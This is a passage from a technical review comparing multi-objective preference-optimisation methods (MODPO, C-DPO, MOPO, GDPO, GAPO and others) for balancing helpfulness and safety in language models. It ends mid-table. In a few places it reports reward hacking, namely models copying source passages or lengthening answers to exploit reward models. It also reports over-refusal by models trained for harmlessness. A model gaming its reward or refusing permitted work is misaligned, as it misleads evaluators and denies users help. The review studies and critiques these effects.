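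Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that pooled labels don't contain enough information to recover people's average reward. For example, the pooled rate of choosing a is 64.5% if half the annotators choose it with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.30, or if everyone chooses it with probability 0.645. The average reward gap is 1.874 in the first case and 0.60 in the second, but anonymous labels look identical in both. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels known to come from the same person to correct DPO's loss approximately.

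Given enough pooled labels, DPO still ranks answers by their average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for reward models and identified the ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule. The ranking depends on which alternatives people compared. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups of users. Raising a third answer's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, although nobody's preferences have changed.

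In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. DPO ranks medium first, although long and short summaries both have a higher average reward. They call this promoting mediocrity. But choosing medium also leaves the worst-off group better off than either alternative would, so whether DPO has failed depends on how one thinks a model should weigh people's interests. A developer can simply decide how to balance helpfulness and safety, but choosing weights for different people also means choosing whose preferences count. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the further objection that even methods designed for diverse preferences may reduce several acceptable answers to a single target.

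### When one overall label is enough

Defenders of ordinary DPO can argue that a good overall label already contains the trade-off users want. Unlike a fixed weighted sum, an annotator who reads two complete answers can give safety more weight for a question about explosives than for one about pasta, and can reject a dangerous answer however helpful it is. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people's preferences combine linearly, which an overall label doesn't require. Separate labels also cost more, and the developer may combine them less well than the annotators would have.

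For a product with one intended balance of objectives, one label per pair can be enough if the annotators resemble the users, follow the same instructions, and can see everything that matters in the two answers. The dataset also needs enough difficult cases for the model to learn how the annotators resolve them. DPO can still overfit these labels, but splitting them by objective wouldn't prevent that. The developer should measure the objectives separately, because a model can have a good overall win rate and still be seriously weak on one of them.

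An overall label is not enough when users want different balances, when the developer expects to change the balance, or when annotators cannot see whether a response meets an important goal. It also fails when annotators label by different priorities from those the finished model has to satisfy, as happened with InstructGPT.

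## Versions of DPO for several objectives and how they tested

When one overall label can't capture several objectives, a developer can change DPO's loss, the prompt, the way each training step combines the objectives, or the labels. Researchers have published methods of each kind since 2023. Most of the tests cover only helpfulness and safety and use models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

### Weighted rewards inside the loss

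Zhou and colleagues designed Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO) to find the model that maximises a weighted sum of rewards without using reinforcement learning. To balance helpfulness and safety, it needs preference pairs labelled for one objective and a reward model for the other.

Write h(y) and s(y) for an answer's helpfulness and safety rewards, and w and v for their weights, which add up to 1. The optimal model for the weighted sum obeys the same formula as in ordinary DPO:

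w · h(y) + v · s(y) = β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + β · log Z

The helpfulness labels depend only on h, so the next step is to solve for it:

h(y) = [ β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) − v · s(y) + β · log Z ] / w

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model cancels log Z, as before, and leaves the loss for a pair with a helpfulness label:

loss = −log σ( [ margin − v · ( s(chosen) − s(rejected) ) ] / w )

The difference in safety scores is a fixed number for each pair. Each further objective adds another term like this. When w = 1, the loss is ordinary DPO. MODPO takes two more lines of code than DPO.

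In the earlier example of answers a and b, MODPO's loss with equal weights is lowest at a margin of 1.874. This matches the result for weighted rewards, whereas weighted losses gave 0.60.

The safety scores change how much each pair affects training. When helpfulness and safety have equal weights and the margin is still zero, a pair's weight in the gradient is 0.88 if the chosen answer is 2 points safer than the rejected one, and 0.12 if it is 2 points less safe. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the more helpful answer is also the safer one.

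But if a pair has a single helpfulness label, MODPO's loss keeps falling as the margin in favor of the chosen answer grows, however unsafe that answer is. At the optimum, the model would always write the answer labeled more helpful, and the safety scores would make no difference. Ordinary DPO has the same infinite target. In practice, the model has to learn to prefer safer answers from the pairs where helpfulness and safety agree, and training has to stop before it learns to prefer the less safe answers in the other pairs.

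When no objective has preference labels, Zhou and colleagues suggest assigning labels at random and putting every real objective into the reward term. Random labels favour neither answer on average, so the best margin is exactly the weighted difference in rewards. That target is finite and close to the one in *Robust Preference Optimization*.

### MODPO against reinforcement learning

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset of answers to provocative prompts with separate human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They started from a 7-billion-parameter reproduction of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and trained one model for each of six weightings of the two objectives. To score safety, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO on the harmlessness labels and used its implicit reward.

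The main comparison tested MODPO against multi-objective RLHF, which fits a reward model to each set of labels and then optimises the weighted sum with reinforcement learning. Two existing reward models relabelled the pairs and later scored the trained models. MODPO did at least as well as RLHF. It was generally better on helpfulness, while RLHF was slightly better on harmlessness, which a model can achieve just by refusing to answer. At β = 0.5 MODPO's lead was clearer, but its models had also moved somewhat further from the reference model.

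MODPO also beat two simpler uses of DPO. One averaged the parameters of a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model. The other trained on both sets of labels at once with weighted DPO losses. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the second method may have done worse because it learned from two noisy sets of labels at the same time. Another possible reason is that minimizing the weighted losses leads to a different model from the one MODPO is designed to produce.

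In a test with the original human labels, GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness and GPT-4 judged harmlessness. MODPO again offered better trade-offs than reinforcement learning, but the test did not include the simpler versions of DPO.

In another task, LLaMA 7B answered questions using a supplied passage. The two objectives were overall preference and either relevance, factuality or completeness. MODPO consistently beat reinforcement learning, and also beat it in a small test with three objectives. The same reward models guided training and scored the answers. When factuality or completeness had a high weight, some models learned to copy text from the passage, which satisfied the reward but did little to answer the question.

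MODPO needed 4.0 GPU-hours per model on the safety task and 9.4 on question answering, compared with 13.8 and 34.0 for reinforcement learning. These figures are dated, since the comparison used first-generation LLaMA models and predates GRPO.

Other researchers have had less success with MODPO. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, found that it gave good trade-offs on Anthropic's dialogue data but poor ones on Reddit summaries, perhaps because the datasets for the two summary objectives contained very different text. Ren, Xiao and colleagues, in *COS-DPO* (2025), used MODPO to train a small model that ranks web pages on five objectives, and it did worse than weighted DPO losses. When they applied MODPO to GPT-2, training became unstable when w was close to zero, because the loss divides by w. They suspect that their way of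 adding trainable tokens to the prompt also contributed.

### Putting the weights in the prompt

MODPO needs a new training run for every weighting. Gupta and colleagues proposed Multi-Objective Online DPO (MO-ODPO), which trains a single model that takes the weights as part of its prompt. Training requires ordinary prompts and one reward model per objective, but no preference pairs.

Each training step draws random weights, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and puts them in front of the prompt. The current model then writes two answers. Each reward model scores both answers without the weights in its input, and the answer with the higher weighted total becomes the chosen answer. The step ends with an ordinary DPO update.

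In the earlier example, answer A beats B with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety. With the weights reversed, A totals 3.4 and B totals 6.8, so B becomes the chosen answer. The model therefore learns different behaviour from the same pair under different prompts. The weighted totals still become a binary label, though, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5.

Gupta and colleagues tested two small versions of Google's PaLM 2 on two tasks, each with two objectives. The dialogue task used helpfulness and harmlessness. The summary task used overall quality and a score for whether the original post supported the summary. That score tended to favour short summaries. They tested each method at 11 weightings of the objectives and scored the outputs with the same reward models used in training. They set β to 0.01, a tenth of DPO's usual value.

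MO-ODPO did better than averaging the parameters of models trained with reinforcement learning, and than reinforcement learning with the objectives' weights in the prompt. It also did better than Rewards-in-Context, which fine-tunes a model on answers labelled with their reward scores. Averaging the parameters of two online DPO models scored highest on each single objective but produced worse compromises between them.

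Because a model can learn to exploit the reward models it trains on, Gupta and colleagues also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 answers. They counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. To win, an answer had to be better on one objective and no worse on the other. MO-ODPO won more often than every other method tested, by 3 to 15%, with the smallest lead over prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning.

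Part of MO-ODPO's advantage came from writing longer answers. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length, MO-ODPO stayed ahead, but the gap shrank a great deal. They ran each experiment once and limited answers to 128 tokens. MO-ODPO also took longer than reinforcement learning, at about 5.2 hours per pass through the data compared with 4.4.

The method's results also depend on which weightings it samples during training. On dialogue, sampling too many extreme weightings produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between. On summaries, sampling too many balanced ones produced a model that made nearly the same compromise whatever weights the prompt specified. Lee and colleagues found a similar sensitivity. Even in a well-trained model, the weights only guide the output, so an answer written under "0.8 harmless" may still be unsafe.

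Gupta and colleagues also used online DPO to train a separate model at each of five fixed weightings, labelling each pair by the weighted total. MO-ODPO did about as well as these models, but covered all the weightings with one model and 40% of the total compute. For a developer who wants a single fixed balance, ordinary online DPO with labels based on the weighted total was already about as good.

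### Conditioning the model on fixed data

COS-DPO also trains one model for many weightings, but it works offline and needs no reward models. It takes a set of preference pairs with labels for each objective. At each step, Ren and colleagues draw random weights, give them to the model, and minimise the weighted sum of the DPO losses:

loss = average over random w of [ w · DPO loss on helpfulness + (1 − w) · DPO loss on safety ]

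A language model takes tokens as input, so it needs a way to receive the objectives' weights as exact numbers. Two small networks turn these weights into a grid of multipliers, which rescales eight trainable vectors placed before the prompt. The model can therefore accept any weighting, including ones not used in training.

The method also lets a developer change β after training. DPO's optimum for a value c times as large is a blend of the trained model and the reference model:

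log π_new(y) = (1 − 1/c) · log π₀(y) + (1/c) · log π(y) + constant

If there are two possible answers, and the reference model gives one a probability of 50% while the trained model gives it 90%, doubling β lowers the 90% to 75%. Ren and colleagues confirmed the pattern on web-page ranking. The formula assumes that training reached the optimum, which DPO runs on language models seldom do. It also applies to whole answers, so blending the two models token by token is only an approximation.

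The language-model test of COS-DPO used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,400 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. It compared one COS-DPO model with 11 models trained separately on weighted DPO losses, and with parameter averaging. Each method was scored by hypervolume, the area between its results and a fixed poor result (a loss of 1.1 on both objectives), where a larger area is better.

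| Method | GPT-2: area | GPT-2: hours | Alpaca 7B: area | Alpaca 7B: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO losses | 0.1767 | 4.2 | 0.1687 | 26.2 |
| Parameter averaging | 0.1840 | 0.8 | 0.1427 | 4.8 |
| COS-DPO | 0.1942 | 0.4 | 0.1689 | 2.4 |

On the larger model, weighted DPO losses and COS-DPO tied. COS-DPO's real gain was in time, since it replaced 11 training runs with one.

The areas are less impressive than they look in the table. A model identical to the reference model has a DPO loss of 0.693 on every pair, which gives an area of (1.1 − 0.693)², or about 0.166. The best area for the 7-billion-parameter model is therefore only 2% larger than with no training, and parameter averaging gives a smaller area than no training. The test also measured loss on labelled pairs, not the quality of new answers, and earlier experiments showed that loss is a poor guide to quality.

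### A limit on average harm

A developer who weights the objectives has to guess how safe the resulting model will be. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) introduced Constrained DPO (C-DPO), which instead sets a limit on average harm and looks for the most helpful model at or below it. C-DPO needs a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, whose scores are positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones.

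The method turns the limit into a price λ on harm and gives each answer the score

reward − λ · cost

Suppose answer A has a reward of 5 and a cost of 6, while B has a reward of 3 and a cost of −2. At λ = 0.1 the scores are 4.4 and 3.2, so A wins. At λ = 0.4 they are 2.6 and 3.8, so B wins. For a given λ, C-DPO relabels every pair in this way and runs ordinary DPO on the new labels. It then samples answers from the trained model and measures their average cost:

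new λ = old λ + step size · ( average cost − limit )

If the model is too harmful, the method raises the penalty for harm. If the model is safer than required, the method lowers the penalty, and the next round puts more weight on helpfulness. After the last round, the method keeps the most helpful model that met the harm limit.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 15,000 BeaverTails pairs for 15 rounds, with a constraint limit of 0. The penalty weight settled at around 0.4. They compared the result with DPO and with Beaver-v1, an existing model trained with constrained reinforcement learning.

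| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

The DPO baseline learned only from helpfulness labels, so its high cost reflects the lack of safety labels and is not evidence about DPO trained on labels for both goals. Beaver-v1 started from a different base model and went far below the cost limit, losing more helpfulness than the test required. The fairer comparison for Beaver-v1 is C-DPO at λ = 1, which was nearly as safe and scored 2.5 points higher on reward. The reward and cost models that scored these answers had also produced the training labels.

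The limit applies only to the average cost, although Liu and colleagues describe the result as a safety guarantee. At λ = 0.4, individual costs had a spread of 16.7 around the average of −0.58. If they followed a bell curve, about 49% of the answers would count as unsafe. In one example from the paper, the λ = 0.4 model explained how to smuggle goods across a border, while the λ = 1 version discussed licences and customs declarations.

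The theory behind the method also doesn't fully apply to the version tested. The proof that DPO finds the right model for a given λ requires labels drawn at random, with win rates that follow the Bradley-Terry model. To save computation, Liu and colleagues always marked the higher-scoring answer as chosen. The same answer in each pair therefore always wins, and the optimum no longer depends on β or on the gap between the two scores.

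For a fixed λ, C-DPO is just DPO with labels from a weighted score. A developer who happened to pick λ = 0.4 at the start would get much the same model from a single run. C-DPO adds a search for λ, which takes up to 15 runs.

### A minimum win rate

Agnihotri and colleagues also use limits, but their method, Multi-Objective Preference Optimization (MOPO), works directly with win rates. It picks one primary objective and sets a minimum for each of the others:

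maximise ( win rate on the primary objective ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

subject to ( win rate on each other objective ) ≥ its minimum

Like IPO, it uses the win probability itself, so one-sided labels don't create an infinite target. If p(y) is an answer's win rate on the primary objective and q(y) its win rate on one other objective, the optimal model is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( [ p(y) + λ · q(y) ] / β )

Here λ is again a weight that increases when the model falls below the minimum. With β = 0.5 and λ = 1, the probability of an answer that always wins on both objectives, relative to one that always loses on both, increases by a factor of about 55. If the answer wins only on the primary objective, the factor is 7.4.

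MOPO then trains the language model to imitate the answers in the dataset, weighting each one by this factor. It doesn't use the DPO loss, and nothing in its own loss lowers the probability of rejected answers, so it should avoid the problem of chosen answers losing probability along with them. However, the derivation requires the answers to come from the reference model, and in the dialogue experiment other models had written them.

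Win rates from a finite dataset are uncertain, so Agnihotri and colleagues wanted to keep a cautious estimate of them above the minimum. The formula in their 2025 preprint has the wrong sign for this, so it gives more weight to favourable records and makes the estimate optimistic. If half the records are wins and half are losses, the average is 0.5. With the formula's scale parameter at 1 and no further allowance for error, the printed version gives 0.62, while the cautious version would give 0.38. This may be only a misprint, but a developer who copied the formula would get looser limits than intended.

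A larger difficulty is setting the minimums. Developers rarely know which levels are achievable, so the practical algorithm resets the minimums at intervals to a fraction of the model's recent win rate and updates the reference model at the same time. With a fraction of 0.9, a win rate of 0.5 could fall to 0.45 after one reset and to 0.30 after five without ever going below the current minimum. The resets make training stable, but because of them the method doesn't provide the fixed safety floor it seems to.

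The main tests used phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. In the one with three objectives, three reward models scored answers to 2,000 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, with these results after rescaling:

| Method | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| DPO on pairs where the objectives agree | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
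| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| Hypervolume maximisation | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

MOPO had the best overall balance, though Rewards-in-Context scored slightly higher on harmlessness. Reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone scored 0.76 on that objective but −0.42 on humour and −0.23 on harmlessness. Ordinary DPO on filtered pairs beat MODPO on two of the three objectives. The table does not include DPO trained on all the labels together.

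In the ICML 2026 version, Agnihotri and colleagues report that MOPO also beat its rivals on models with several billion parameters.

### Steps that help both objectives

The methods so far define what to optimise, while another group leaves the DPO losses alone and changes how a training step combines their gradients. The standard tool is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which uses the shortest of all weighted averages of the gradients.

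In the earlier example, with gradients of (4, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for safety, the plain average made safety worse. The shortest weighted average puts 3/13 of the weight on helpfulness and 10/13 on safety, which gives (0.15, 0.77). A small step in that direction improves both objectives by the same amount. When no direction helps both, the shortest average is zero and training stops.

The calculation also shows that the developer loses control over the weights. The algorithm put 23% of the weight on helpfulness because the helpfulness gradient was long, and it would have done so even if the developer had asked for 80%. Any version meant for balancing objectives therefore needs a way to take the developer's weights into account. It also needs a separate gradient for each objective, and for a 7-billion-parameter model each gradient takes 28 gigabytes at standard precision, unless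 training is limited to a small part of the network.

MGDA-Decoupled, from April 2026, builds on MGDA. RACO, introduced by Chen, Li and colleagues in February 2026, searches for shared directions between DPO gradients and can converge only to a Pareto-critical point.

That guarantee is weak when labels conflict. On a single pair with opposite labels, no step improves both objectives. Every margin is therefore Pareto-critical, including the starting one, and a rule that accepts only shared improvements would never change it. The developer has to choose the trade-off. If the developer puts a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, minimizing the weighted DPO losses would move the margin to log 4, or about 1.39.

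Shared directions can help more when the conflict comes from the network, for example when training a model to refuse weapons questions also affects its answers about cooking. Even then, the multi-task results suggest that a well-tuned weighted sum may do as well.

### Filtering pairs and merging labels

The simplest changes to DPO leave the loss and the optimiser as they are. Xu and colleagues' Reward Consistency Sampling keeps only the preference pairs on which the objectives agree, but loses most of the gain in helpfulness. Similarly, in the MOPO experiment, DPO on agreeing pairs improved helpfulness slightly and barely changed the other two scores.

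BFPO, presented at ICLR 2025, keeps the conflicting pairs and combines helpfulness and safety into a single label. Suppose each pair has a helpfulness label and each answer is marked safe or unsafe. If both answers are safe, the combined label can favor the more helpful one. If only one is safe, it can favor that one, even if it is less helpful. If both are unsafe, a sensible rule might favor the less helpful one, because the more helpful of two replies about making a weapon, for example, is probably the more dangerous.

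Merging labels resolves each conflict between them before training, using a rule that can vary with the case. As with any single label, the developer fixes the trade-off in advance. MO-ODPO and C-DPO also merge labels, by comparing weighted scores. The main difference is that MO-ODPO does this for new answers at every step, while C-DPO does it once per round.

### How the tests compare

The obvious baseline for all these methods is DPO trained on the labels for every objective together, with the mix of labels tuned. Only two of the five tests below included it.

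| Method | Largest language model with detailed results | Objectives | DPO on pooled labels as a baseline | Who or what scored the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | 7B | 2, and 3 in a small test | Yes, with weighted losses | Mostly the reward models behind the training labels; GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in one test |
| MO-ODPO | PaLM 2 XS | 2 | No, but online DPO at fixed weightings | The training reward models; Gemini 1.0 Ultra in one test |
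| COS-DPO | 7B | 2 | Yes, with weighted losses | Loss on labelled test pairs |
| C-DPO | 7B | 2 | No, DPO on helpfulness only | The training reward and cost models |
| MOPO | 1.3B | 2 and 3 | No, DPO on agreeing pairs | The reward models that defined the objectives |

No test had an independent judge compare a new method's answers with those of DPO trained on pooled labels. Zhou and colleagues used outside judges, but only to compare their method with reinforcement learning. Gupta and colleagues used Gemini as a judge, but to compare their method with other methods that adjust to different weightings. None of the five used human judges.

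Scoring with the training reward models is a fair way to compare how well methods learned the intended goal if those models supplied the labels for every method. But the scores don't measure whether the goal was a good one, and a model can raise them by exploiting the reward models' mistakes. The length effect in MO-ODPO and the copied passages in MODPO are both signs of such exploitation.

Ordinary DPO came close to the multi-objective versions more often than the papers' headline claims suggest. Weighted DPO losses tied with COS-DPO on the 7-billion-parameter model and beat MODPO at ranking web pages. Online DPO at a fixed weighting matched MO-ODPO. C-DPO reduces to ordinary DPO once the weight on harm is known. Ordinary DPO fell behind most clearly in the MODPO experiments, where weighted losses did consistently worse than MODPO at both values of β, though the results were scored only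 by reward models.

Convenience is therefore the strongest reason to use a new method. Putting the weights in the prompt or in a few trainable vectors replaces many training runs with one, and searching for the right penalty on harm saves the developer from guessing it. There is much less evidence that these methods reach better trade-offs than a well-tuned mix of labels, and hardly any of it covers more than three objectives in a language model.

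## Whether reinforcement learning balances objectives better

Some researchers argue that developers should use reinforcement learning instead of DPO when goals conflict. Reinforcement learning can score each goal separately, so nobody has to combine helpfulness and safety into one label. A developer can then change the balance by changing the weight on each score, without collecting new labels. The scores also apply to answers the model writes during training, so the model gets feedback on the compromises it is currently making.

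Suppose a model writes the earlier answers A, B and C in one group, with helpfulness and safety scores of (9, 2), (6, 7) and (2, 9). GRPO turns the weighted totals into advantages, the normalised scores it trains on. With equal weights, the advantages are −0.71, +1.41 and −0.71, so training favours B. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, they are +1.07, +0.27 and −1.34, so training favours A.

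DPO trained on a fixed set of overall human labels can't make this switch. But the benefit comes mostly from scoring each objective separately and generating new answers during training, and DPO can do both, as MO-ODPO does. GRPO keeps some information that DPO discards, because it uses every answer in the group and partly accounts for how far apart their scores are. A DPO pair of A over C, for example, leaves out B.

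### A promised comparison with DPO

In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025), Li, Li and colleagues at HydroX AI argued for using GRPO to balance conflicting goals. They collected 7,000 prompts designed to provoke bad answers and trained a small network to score answers from 0 to 1 on politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. They used GRPO to train three Qwen-2.5 models on the sum of the four scores, with four answers per prompt and no KL penalty.

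| Model | Politeness | Meaningfulness | Actionability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.53 → 0.66 | 0.42 → 0.70 |
| 7B | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.62 → 0.82 |
| 14B | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.67 → 0.85 |

Every score rose at every model size, but the same network supplied the training reward and scored the results. In a small blind test of the 7-billion-parameter model, three people preferred the trained version's answer on 72% of 100 prompts and the original's on 10%.

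In their abstract, Li and colleagues say they compare GRPO with PPO and DPO, and they highlight that GRPO needs much less computation. In the text, they say a full comparison was "beyond our resources" and speculate instead. Their results table compares the trained models only with the same models before training. Someone who read just the abstract could cite the paper as evidence that GRPO beats DPO on conflicting goals. But the paper contains no DPO run, although Li and colleagues note that they could have turned their scores into preference pairs for DPO.

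The method also uses scalarisation, with all four weights set to 1. A polite refusal with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 1.0 totals 2.5, as does a useful but dangerous answer with scores of 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so GRPO would treat the two as equally good.

To test whether separate scores helped, Li and colleagues trained another reward model to predict the combined score directly, and used it to train the smallest language model. Safety reached 0.72, but meaningfulness fell by 0.02 and the language model refused somewhat too often. They concluded that separate scores had kept the goals in balance. But in both cases GRPO received a single number per answer, which did not identify the goal an answer had failed. The two reward models may have made different errors, and a difference this small could also be due to chance.

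### What GRPO loses when it adds rewards first

Adding rewards before normalising them can also erase the difference between meeting one goal and meeting both. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for being short. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO's advantages are −1 and +1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better answer now meets both goals.

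*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward within the group before adding the results. In the example, the better answer's advantage is then 1 if it meets one goal and 2 if it meets both. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

The difference is easier to see in a group of four:

| Answer | Correct | Short | Sum | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before rescaling |
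|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but long | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Wrong but short | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong but short | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO rewards the one correct answer as much as each of the two short wrong ones. GDPO gives the correct answer more credit because correctness is rarer than shortness in this group.

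However, GDPO doesn't separate every combination of rewards. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. All the totals are 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO's advantages would be nonzero, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, so GDPO's advantages are zero too.

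Normalising each reward can also discard useful information about how far apart the scores are. Suppose one answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 6.9 for safety, and another scores 2 and 7.0. The first has the higher total, 15.9 against 9.0. If these are the only two answers in the group, GDPO gives the safety gap of 0.1 the same weight as the helpfulness gap of 7, so both answers get an advantage of zero.

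### Tests of GDPO

In the first test, models learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for using the required format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and used the right format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. A simpler fix, which leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, also distinguishes reward totals of 1 and 2 in the two-answer case, but the model trained with it reached 29.3% accuracy and never used the right format.

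For mathematics, Liu and colleagues rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on AIME 2024.

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

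GDPO beat GRPO on both accuracy and brevity, but both methods left all three models with shorter and less accurate answers on AIME than before training. For the smallest model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped. GDPO then recovered most of the lost correctness, whereas GRPO's correctness began falling again after about 400 steps.

Across five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO gave fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and less accurate in four, though Liu and colleagues describe it as consistently better. In programming, with rewards for passing tests, brevity and freedom from bugs, programs from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's had fewer bugs and its answers were less often too long. Other developers have since adopted GDPO, including for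 search in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) and for image prompts in *APE* (2026).

### Weights that fail to change the balance

The mathematics experiments also test the claim that reinforcement learning makes rebalancing easy. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. At length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 points. The model clearly relaxed its answer length only at 0.25. When one goal is much easier than the other, the model tends to optimize the easier one whatever the weights.

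In GRPO, a weight can cancel out. If all four answers in a group are wrong and two are short, the total rewards are w, w, 0 and 0, where w is the weight on length. After normalisation, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, whether w is 1 or 0.25.

Changing the reward rule worked better than changing the reward weights. Giving the length reward only to correct answers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy under GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its level before training, but the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this rule, lowering the weight on length steadily relaxed the limit. A developer could use the same rule in DPO to choose the better answer in each pair, so the result supports careful reward design more than reinforcement learning.

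### Rescaling gradients

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rewards separate and changes how PPO combines their gradients. Its method, GAPO, builds on MGDA, which improves all objectives equally and so can hold back an objective that has a lot of room to improve. GAPO scales the gradients to the same length, then finds their shortest weighted average.

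With the earlier gradients of (4, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for safety, the scaled versions are (1, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the resulting direction is (0.15, 0.35). It improves helpfulness 2.8 times as fast as safety. When there are only two objectives, the shortest average of two equally long gradients is always the plain average, so GAPO in this form amounts to normalising and adding, much as GDPO does with rewards. (Another form divides by the squared length.)

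A version called P-GAPO lets users set the weights, but it no longer guarantees that both objectives improve. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the direction in the example becomes (0.66, 0.14), which makes safety worse.

Li and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows the GAPO form with equally long gradients, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless answers |
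|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| PPO on helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| PPO on harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF, with a limit on harm | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

The two single-goal runs show that reinforcement learning can badly damage a goal it leaves out. The model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts. GAPO had the best balance, though the scores in the table came from the same reward models that guided training. GPT-4o also rated GAPO above Safe RLHF on a separate and much smaller set of prompts.

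P-GAPO did better than an ordinary weighted sum of rewards in most cases at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. Both methods clearly beat averaging the parameters of the two single-goal models. Li and colleagues computed the competing gradients only for the network's last layer to save memory, so the method could miss conflicts in other layers. They say GAPO could also be combined with DPO, but they did not train a DPO model for comparison.

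### Training specialists and merging them

Large developers face a related problem because they want one model to be good at mathematics, programming, web search, conversation and many other tasks. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a model with reinforcement learning on all its tasks at once. In 2026 several developers began training a specialist model for each area and then merging these models into one.

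The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives one reason as the "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. Lambert offers the same explanation in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 podcast with a former colleague. He adds that the change also suits large organisations because separate teams can train specialists in parallel.

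The usual merging method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer, and the specialist for that kind of task acts as its teacher. Each token earns the reward

log( teacher's probability / student's probability )

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is +1.10. If the teacher instead gives it 0.05, the reward is −1.39. The student gets this feedback on every token it generates, instead of one score for the whole answer.

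Xiaomi's merged model reduced the trade-off between skills but did not eliminate it. The model matched or beat the best teacher on eight of twelve tests. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 89.3 to 94.1, just above the mathematics teacher's 93.9. But its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, and it scored 45.4 on the web-search test BrowseComp, below its teacher's 51.7.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives a different reason for training specialist models. As NVIDIA added tasks, each task contributed fewer examples to a training batch, which weakened its signal and made the mixture hard to balance. The company trained more than ten specialists and merged them in two rounds.

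| Test | After mixed reinforcement learning | After merging | Specialist | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
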